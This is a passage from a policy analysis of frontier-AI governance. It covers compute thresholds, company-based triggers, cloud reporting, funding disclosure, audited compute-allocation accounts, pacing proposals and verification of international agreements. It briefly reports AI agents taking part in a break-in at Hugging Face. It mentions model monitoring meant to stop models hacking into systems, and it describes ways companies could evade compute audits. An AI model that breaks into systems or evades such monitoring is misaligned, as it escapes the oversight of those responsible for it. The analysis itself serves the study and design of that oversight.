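The most serious problem with compute thresholds is that better methods keep reducing the compute a given capability takes. If methods improve 3x a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ FLOP a little over two years from now. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model with about a third of the compute that the EU set as its threshold. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship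 between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to work well.

### Why lawmakers use them anyway

The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can tell in advance whether it will cross one. Large training runs take a lot of planning, and developers have to set aside the chips beforehand. The AI Act's preamble gives this as a reason developers can notify the Commission before training ends. Developers can't get the same warning from a test of dangerous capabilities, because they have to train the model before they can test it.

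Compute is also fairly easy to estimate. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do but notes that it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. Capability tests are harder to standardise, and a developer can get a low score by making little effort to bring out its model's abilities.

A threshold also exempts small developers, since a university group with a few million dollars cannot afford $140 million in chips. Some models above the threshold will turn out to be harmless, but it is reasonable to require a company that can afford such a run to complete some paperwork and testing. The threshold is a tolerable way to decide which developers to question but a poor measure of danger, so a regulator should not assume that models below it are safe.

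A compute threshold is hard to keep up to date because no single number can serve two sensible aims for long. The EU's stated aim is to cover the most advanced models. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year, so a threshold that covers only those models has to rise at about the same rate. But a threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability has to fall as better methods let developers reach that capability with less compute.

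The European Commission can amend its thresholds without a new law. In California the legislature has to amend them, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which must begin by January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders could verify this.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

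An entity-based trigger applies the rules to a company because of its size or spending. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and proposed spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. A company above the threshold would have duties covering all its frontier work, including experiments and models it never releases. The rules would therefore apply to OpenAI even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

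The state laws already use a weak version of this idea. Most of their duties apply only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The revenue condition exempts small companies from these duties, but revenue is a poor indicator of who is doing frontier research.

The clearest problem with the revenue line is Safe Superintelligence, which has billions of dollars but no customers. If it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have to give California a short report when it released the model and notify the state of critical incidents. It would not have to publish a safety framework or send in its assessments of internal risks. None of the three states could fine it under these provisions for failing to report, because the fines apply only to developers above the revenue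 line.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a better trigger for such a company, because it covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models. *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026) describes the agreement to replace this trigger with the $500 million revenue condition, which brought New York closer to California. The change made the law simpler for companies that operate in both states but left out well-funded laboratories that sell nothing.

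With a spending trigger, companies could dispute which costs count as AI research, and a large firm could move work to a partner unless the law counted spending by affiliates and contractors. The trigger would also miss a small group that copies a dangerous capability cheaply. A law could address this by covering any developer that exceeds either a spending limit or a compute threshold, instead of requiring it to exceed two limits, as the states do now.

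Spending is the more useful measure for judging whether funding speeds up frontier capability. It rises when a laboratory receives investors' money, and it includes the cost of experiments that may produce better methods. It also includes rent for chips that another company has bought with borrowed money.

### Duties for cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, so the companies that own the data centres could also report on these developers. Such rules resemble the "know your customer" duties of banks. A cloud company would check who its largest customers are, find out who ultimately controls them and tell the government when one orders enough computing power to train a frontier model.

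The supplier's billing records contain the necessary figures. On the assumptions used above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A law could require a report whenever a customer orders a set share of those hours within a few months. Since companies reserve large clusters well in advance, the government might learn of a programme before training begins.

The United States has come close several times to requiring computing suppliers to identify customers who train large models. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not adopted it when Trump revoked the order a year later. In California, SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train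 a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. The export rule of November 2026 requires suppliers to find out whether a Chinese company is using their chips, but it doesn't create a general system for reporting training.

Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rents, but not always how the customer uses them. Training and serving users tend to produce different patterns of network traffic, though a customer could disguise them. A customer could also divide its work between several suppliers, so somebody would have to combine their reports. Google and Meta mostly use their own data centres, so they would have to report on themselves. Google would have little reason to volunteer unfavourable information about Anthropic, since it profits from the company's success.

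### What regulators would learn about funding

None of these rules requires a developer to explain how it paid for a training programme. Under Biden's order, the government would have learned where the largest clusters were and who planned to train on them, but not who had financed the chips. The EU requires developers to document the compute, duration and energy use of training. The Commission can use these figures to estimate what a model cost, but not to find out where the money came from.

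New York's law has the most direct disclosure requirement about money. A privately held large developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. It must renew the statement every two years or when something important changes. The version of Illinois's law that the Senate passed has a similar requirement, with yearly renewal. Such a list would show Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI but not an investor's 4% stake, even if that investor had put in billions of dollars.

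The requirement is much looser for publicly traded companies, which only have to list owners of 50% or more. Going public therefore removes Amazon and Google from Anthropic's list, although its stock market filings still name them. An investor can also have a great deal of financial influence over a developer while owning only a small share of it. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus, which could be worth $105 billion, would not appear on a list of owners. Neither would cloud credit, Broadcom's guaranteed debt or most long leases.

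Cloud companies' reports would come closer to showing the effect of funding, because they could record what each customer ordered, when it would get the chips and who had promised to pay. A regulator would still have to estimate what would have happened without the funding. New York's office could make that estimate possible by using its rulemaking power to ask for reports of large guarantees and forward orders.

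### Prospects for a federal law

The three states have similar thresholds but differ on deadlines, audits and owners. A federal law could replace their rules with a single set, either stricter or weaker. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it. California and New York can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as their own. Under the Senate's version of the Illinois law, the state could accept federal rules only if they also required equivalent audits.

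Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in November 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, a podcast that argues for much stronger AI regulation. If those figures are right and all Democrats agree, an AI bill needs only four Republican votes to reach the 60 normally required in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Trump opposes binding AI rules, so a strong separate law is unlikely unless he changes his mind or a large part of his party votes against him.

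Public opinion is less of an obstacle. 80,000 Hours cites polling in which four in five Americans, including nearly 80% of Republicans, wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. It also expects some narrower measures to win support from both parties, such as protection for whistleblowers, incident reports to Congress and a duty to secure model weights. Some of these could pass as part of the yearly defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto. Federal incident reporting could plausibly become law this way, but support for making developers report training compute or funding is less obvious.

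Congress could obtain some of this information without passing a law. 80,000 Hours suggests asking company staff under oath which models they are training and how much compute they are using. Committees can also subpoena documents such as chip contracts and loan guarantees. With Democratic majorities choosing the committee chairs from January 2027, this is the quickest way for the federal government to find out what the largest training programmes consist of and who is paying for them.

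## Outside auditors and accounts of how compute is used

A developer can raise billions of dollars and still slow down its research if it uses the chips it buys to serve customers. Outsiders can't reliably check whether it uses them that way. Two proposals from November 2026 would have auditors examine regular accounts of how each company uses its compute. This would go further than the promises leading developers made earlier that year, which mostly concern safety practices.

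### The letter and the two essays

In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but didn't yet call for one. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Fortune (2026) suggests that the cautious wording may reflect politics at the time. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models with few clear rules, and Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with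 export controls.

A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. Altman then said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Being able to check who has slowed down lets companies make promises that depend on what their rivals do, though it doesn't remove the temptation to carry on.

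In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research. He did not want them to stop training models.

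Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they can check this "at the level of nuts and bolts". He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic's evaluators depend on a promise by the company rather than on legal authority. As he describes the role, they would check and report but not approve training runs.

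The evaluators had begun work by November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Amodei also wrote that a leading company has more power to raise its rivals' standards, but conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which is close to admitting that money for Anthropic can speed up its competitors. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi replies that Anthropic draws others into two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he expects the second race to end in safety practices that are far from adequate.

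### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and keeps them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
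- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The layers do not cover how much compute a company uses for research or how fast it may advance. The government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing.

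On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

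A company that misses these dates faces no fine. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord created no new regulatory requirements and that "morally binding" was Trump's description. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company's board decides how to respond. Illinois, however, will enforce the audits it requires with fines.

How useful an auditor is depends largely on access. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written by a group that forecasts AI progress, distinguishes several levels:

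- Public documents only.
- Answers to set questions and permission to run tests, which METR had when it wrote its Frontier Risk Report.
- An employee's access to company systems, similar to what METR has had at Anthropic.
- A place inside the company, where the auditor can also talk to staff and watch them work.
- Direct measurement of what the chips do, for example with devices that copy the traffic between machines.

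An auditor with only public documents can compare a company's statements with one another, but not with what the company does. To check how the company uses compute, the auditor needs at least as much access as an employee, because the evidence is in internal records.

### How a compute account works

The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular accounts of how a company uses its compute, checked by outside auditors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any rule on the pace of AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs such accounts. A company with chips that auditors couldn't see could break nearly any rule. If a law banned a new model from doing AI research for nine months, for example, auditors would have to know that none of the company's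 chips were running it for that purpose.

A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described a method:

1. The company logs every job its chips run, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. Entries for research include the code and data. Entries for running a finished model show which model it was and, where customers ask questions, whether the results feed into training.
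2. It converts the hours into one unit, such as hours on an H100.
3. AI systems and staff classify the jobs by purpose. The company also estimates how much of its compute stood idle.
4. An outside auditor checks the records and the classification.
5. The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks. It explains the method, estimates the error and lists discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.

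The conversion in step 2 can change the result a lot. Suppose 1,000 H100s serve customers while 1,000 newer chips, each 2.5 times as fast, do research. Research then gets 71% of the compute, but a company that counted all its chips equally would report 50%. If the company publishes its conversion ratios, outsiders can notice that it counted the chips equally.

Compute use is hard to classify because much research makes models both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capability as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, so reinforcement learning from human feedback would count. This definition leaves companies less room to evade a cap on capabilities research, but the cap would also limit some useful safety work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want accounting standards that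 are hard to game and don't discourage companies from reducing risk, but those two aims conflict here.

### What a 20% share would do

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities research and another 2% on serving customers in ways that later feed into training, for a total of 66%. With pacing, the total falls to 20%.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
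|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else, including safety work and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

The starting point is realistic, since the Tom's Hardware estimate of Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use comes to at least 66% of its compute bill. This spending includes safety research, so the share for capabilities research was probably somewhat lower.

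Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute grows 5x a year, the time it takes to make up the difference is

log(3.3) / log(5) = 0.74 years,

or about nine months. After that, the company does as much research as it did before the cut, and its research compute still grows 5x a year. The cut has delayed the company once without lowering its growth rate.

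The 5x figure is the yearly growth in compute for the largest training runs, and a company's total compute may grow more slowly. If it grows 4x a year, the delay is about ten months. If it grows 3.3x a year, as the world's AI compute has recently, the delay is a year.

To slow the growth of research compute, a company would have to keep reducing the share. If the share fell from 20% to 10% and then 5% in successive years, research compute would grow 2.5x a year instead of 5x. Capping the amount of research compute, rather than its share, would stop the growth.

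New capital can still speed up research when research gets a fixed share of compute. If new investors paid for 3.3 times as many chips, 20% of them would provide as much compute for research as 66% of the old ones did. A funder who wanted to avoid acceleration would therefore need to limit the total amount of research compute. Audited accounts would make that limit enforceable, because a lender or investor could write it into the contract and check the figures.

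### Errors and evasion

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong incentive to get around it. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then, with extra measures. Their summary doesn't say whether this means 6% of total compute or 6% of the reported figure. The first is more likely, because the accounts use shares of total compute. In that case, a company that reported using 20% of its compute for capabilities research might really use up to 26%, and the nine-month delay would shrink to about seven months. If they mean 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 21%, and the delay would hardly change.

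Auditors have to establish both that the company describes its visible compute correctly and that it has no other compute. To look for hidden compute, they can compare the logs with purchases, leases, power use and suppliers' records. A developer might also split its work across several cloud companies to stay below a limit. Seferis and Fist think cloud companies could probably detect this with realistic monitoring (*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*).

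Random samples help against misclassification. Suppose 5% of the compute that a company labels as harmless really does capabilities research. If auditors draw 30 projects at random, in proportion to the compute they use, the chance that at least one of the mislabelled projects is among them is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

If only 1% is mislabelled, the chance that the auditor checks any of it is 26% for one report but over 99% for a year of fortnightly reports. The auditor still has to recognise what the project really is, which is harder than selecting it for checking when the company has written a misleading description.

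A company can also mislead auditors without any executive lying directly, since staff who want to meet a target will tend to classify doubtful projects in whatever way helps them meet it. Dean and Larsen want each report to state explicitly that the company is not using outside compute for its research and has not misclassified its own compute. They suggest that companies first include the reports in the safety framework that California requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. An executive who could be sued over a wrong number has good reason to check the figures before publishing them.

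### Other rules that auditors could check

A cap on research compute is one option among several. The AI Futures Project described four in the summer of 2026.

| Rule | What auditors would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All compute serves customers, which amounts to a temporary pause | That no chips do anything else | Companies could prepare training data beforehand |
| At least 70% serves customers and 25% does published safety research | The shares, and that companies publish the safety work | Most of the delay comes while AI is still less dangerous |
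| Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models do such work | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Each company's risk of catastrophe stays below a limit, such as 1% a month | Independent assessors' estimates | The estimates depend on judgement, and companies will press for low ones |

Because the second rule requires publication, auditors don't have to decide whether a safety project also improves capability. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for the work and then share the results with its rivals. The group would start with 5% and increase it to 25% once the method worked. The plan would leave 5% of the compute for capabilities research, and the group assumes that safety research would improve capability about as much as another 5% would. Reducing the effective share for capabilities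 research from 66% to 10% would cause a delay of about 14 months at fivefold annual growth.

The group regards the risk limit as the best rule in theory, because it would slow companies only when that made development safer. It accepts a limit as high as 1% a month because it thinks the alternatives are worse. If each of three companies ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% after about 17 months. The group estimates that the chance would be 75% if development went at full speed, though it is very uncertain about both figures.

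The Institute for Progress wants to set thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks, and to shift resources only when a company crosses one. This avoids slowing useful work unnecessarily, but someone still has to measure what the company's AI is doing, and compute accounts would help with that too.

### Software overhang

Regulators could delay large training runs and leave other research alone. Lifland objects that developers would then keep finding better methods without using them. He calls this build-up of unused progress a software overhang. It resembles the hardware overhang, except that developers accumulate methods instead of chips.

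If methods improve 3x a year, a one-year ban on large runs leaves the developer with unused methods equivalent to tripling its compute. By the earlier estimate that ten times the compute adds 15 index points, its next model would gain about 7 points at once. If methods improve 10x a year, it would gain 15 points, roughly a year of recent progress. Any new chips would add to the jump. Rivals that faced no ban could also steal the unused methods and apply them immediately.

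This is why Lifland wants to limit research compute as well as training runs. But Barnett (2025) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute each took to develop. Researchers with only eight H100s could have developed about half of them.

A count of improvements doesn't show how much each one contributed, and Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain from 2012 to 2023 to a few changes that help mainly at large scale. Barnett also found that the compute needed for the more demanding improvements doubles every year. Still, 20% of a leading developer's compute is far more than eight chips. A 20% cap would probably slow the development of new methods less than it slowed training, so it would reduce the software overhang but not prevent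 it.

### Agreements between states

A state can cheat in ways that a company can't, such as by building secret data centres, tampering with chips before delivery or ordering inspectors to leave. So far, the United States and China have gone no further than agreeing on a way to report AI incidents to each other. An agreement to limit frontier training would require at least counting the chips, inspecting the places that hold them and checking what they compute.

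Chip counts are the most practical of these checks today. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 145,000 H100s for 100 days. At the power per chip allowed for the EU's large gigafactories, these would draw about 220 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or an electricity company. But if training becomes 3x more efficient each year, an equally capable model will need only about 24 megawatts two years later, so inspectors will have to find smaller sites as an agreement goes on.

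According to the UN (2025), inspectors can verify, now or soon, how much compute there is, roughly where it is, and how it is divided between training and running models. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and argues that inspectors who worked on site, examined the equipment and questioned the staff could already make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide.

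That is plausible for a data centre that is supposed to be switched off. It is much less plausible for one that may do some kinds of work and not others, because a person standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed tools for this problem at a meeting held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The main ones are:

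- Recomputation: the inspector reruns a random piece of the logged work on a trusted machine and compares the results.
- Confidential computing: the chip keeps data encrypted and signs a statement about which program it ran. Some Nvidia chips already offer this, though not at the level of protection that military rivals would want.
- Zero-knowledge proofs: the developer proves mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing the data. A prototype for large training runs may be about three years away.
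- Analog sensors: instruments measure physical signals, such as power use, without reading any data.

Large training runs that use several data centres also pose a problem, because information leaving one site might go to unmonitored chips. When Naci posted a compute-monitoring design on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested that inspectors could partly solve this by monitoring every site in the run and matching each transfer out of one site with a transfer into another. Another reader pointed out that a detector's false alarm rate limits what inspectors can conclude from an alarm. If they check 10,000 jobs and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, they get ten false alarms, each of which could look like an accusation against a nuclear power.

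Checking that data centres only run finished models would be simpler than judging each job. Training requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than running a model does, so inspectors could restrict the connections between machines. The AI Futures Project wants governments to develop ways of converting data centres to this restricted use in advance. Without them, the group thinks, a sudden agreement might require both countries to switch off most of their AI chips. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investment in verification now affects which agreements will be politically possible later.

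### Secrets, cost, rivals and state power

The logs would contain much of what a competitor or spy wants to know, including code and training data. Every auditor with access is another person whom a foreign agency could bribe. Companies could limit these risks by making auditors work on site. The AI Futures Project suggests having AI systems do some of the auditing, because the company can wipe their memories afterwards. METR's access at Anthropic shows that a company can accept the risk of giving access to a small trusted group. American companies would find it much harder to accept Chinese inspectors.

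Customers have secrets too, and some pay for services that don't keep a record of their conversations. Dean and Larsen would leave those transcripts out of the logs, so auditors would have less evidence that the compute used for those conversations served customers.

The records should be fairly cheap to keep, since companies already have to track which team or customer uses their chips. A cap could eventually cost much more. Anthropic earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and it is short of compute, so moving chips from research to customers might raise its income at first. It would lose money later if a rival that hadn't slowed down released a better model.

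Society would also wait longer for whatever benefits better AI brings. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, therefore recommends measures that would have few downsides even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous, such as more transparency and research on verification. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether aggressive pacing would be good today. The answer depends heavily on when AI can fully replace human programmers, and their median estimates for that range from 2027 to 2030. They all favour moderate trials now, because companies and auditors need practice.

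A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Verified accounts would let companies promise to stay at 20% as long as their rivals do. However, Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce.

The same worry applies to China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because it would have less American work to copy. If so, the United States could slow down for some months without losing its lead, and speed up again if China came close. The group also thinks better security during the slowdown could leave the United States with a larger lead.

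The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require pacing today. A reader of its post objected that no existing law explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. Ordering companies to stop research would go much further than Biden's reporting rule did, and courts might well require a new law from Congress.

Such a law would also give officials more power over the companies, and Fist and colleagues warn against creating an agency that somebody is likely to misuse. The danger is real, given how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. Under a rule that relies on risk assessments, a government that dislikes a company could find assessors willing to call the company's models too risky, and bias would be hard to prove. A cap that sets the same share for every company would be harder to use against one of them, because auditors could compare the numbers.
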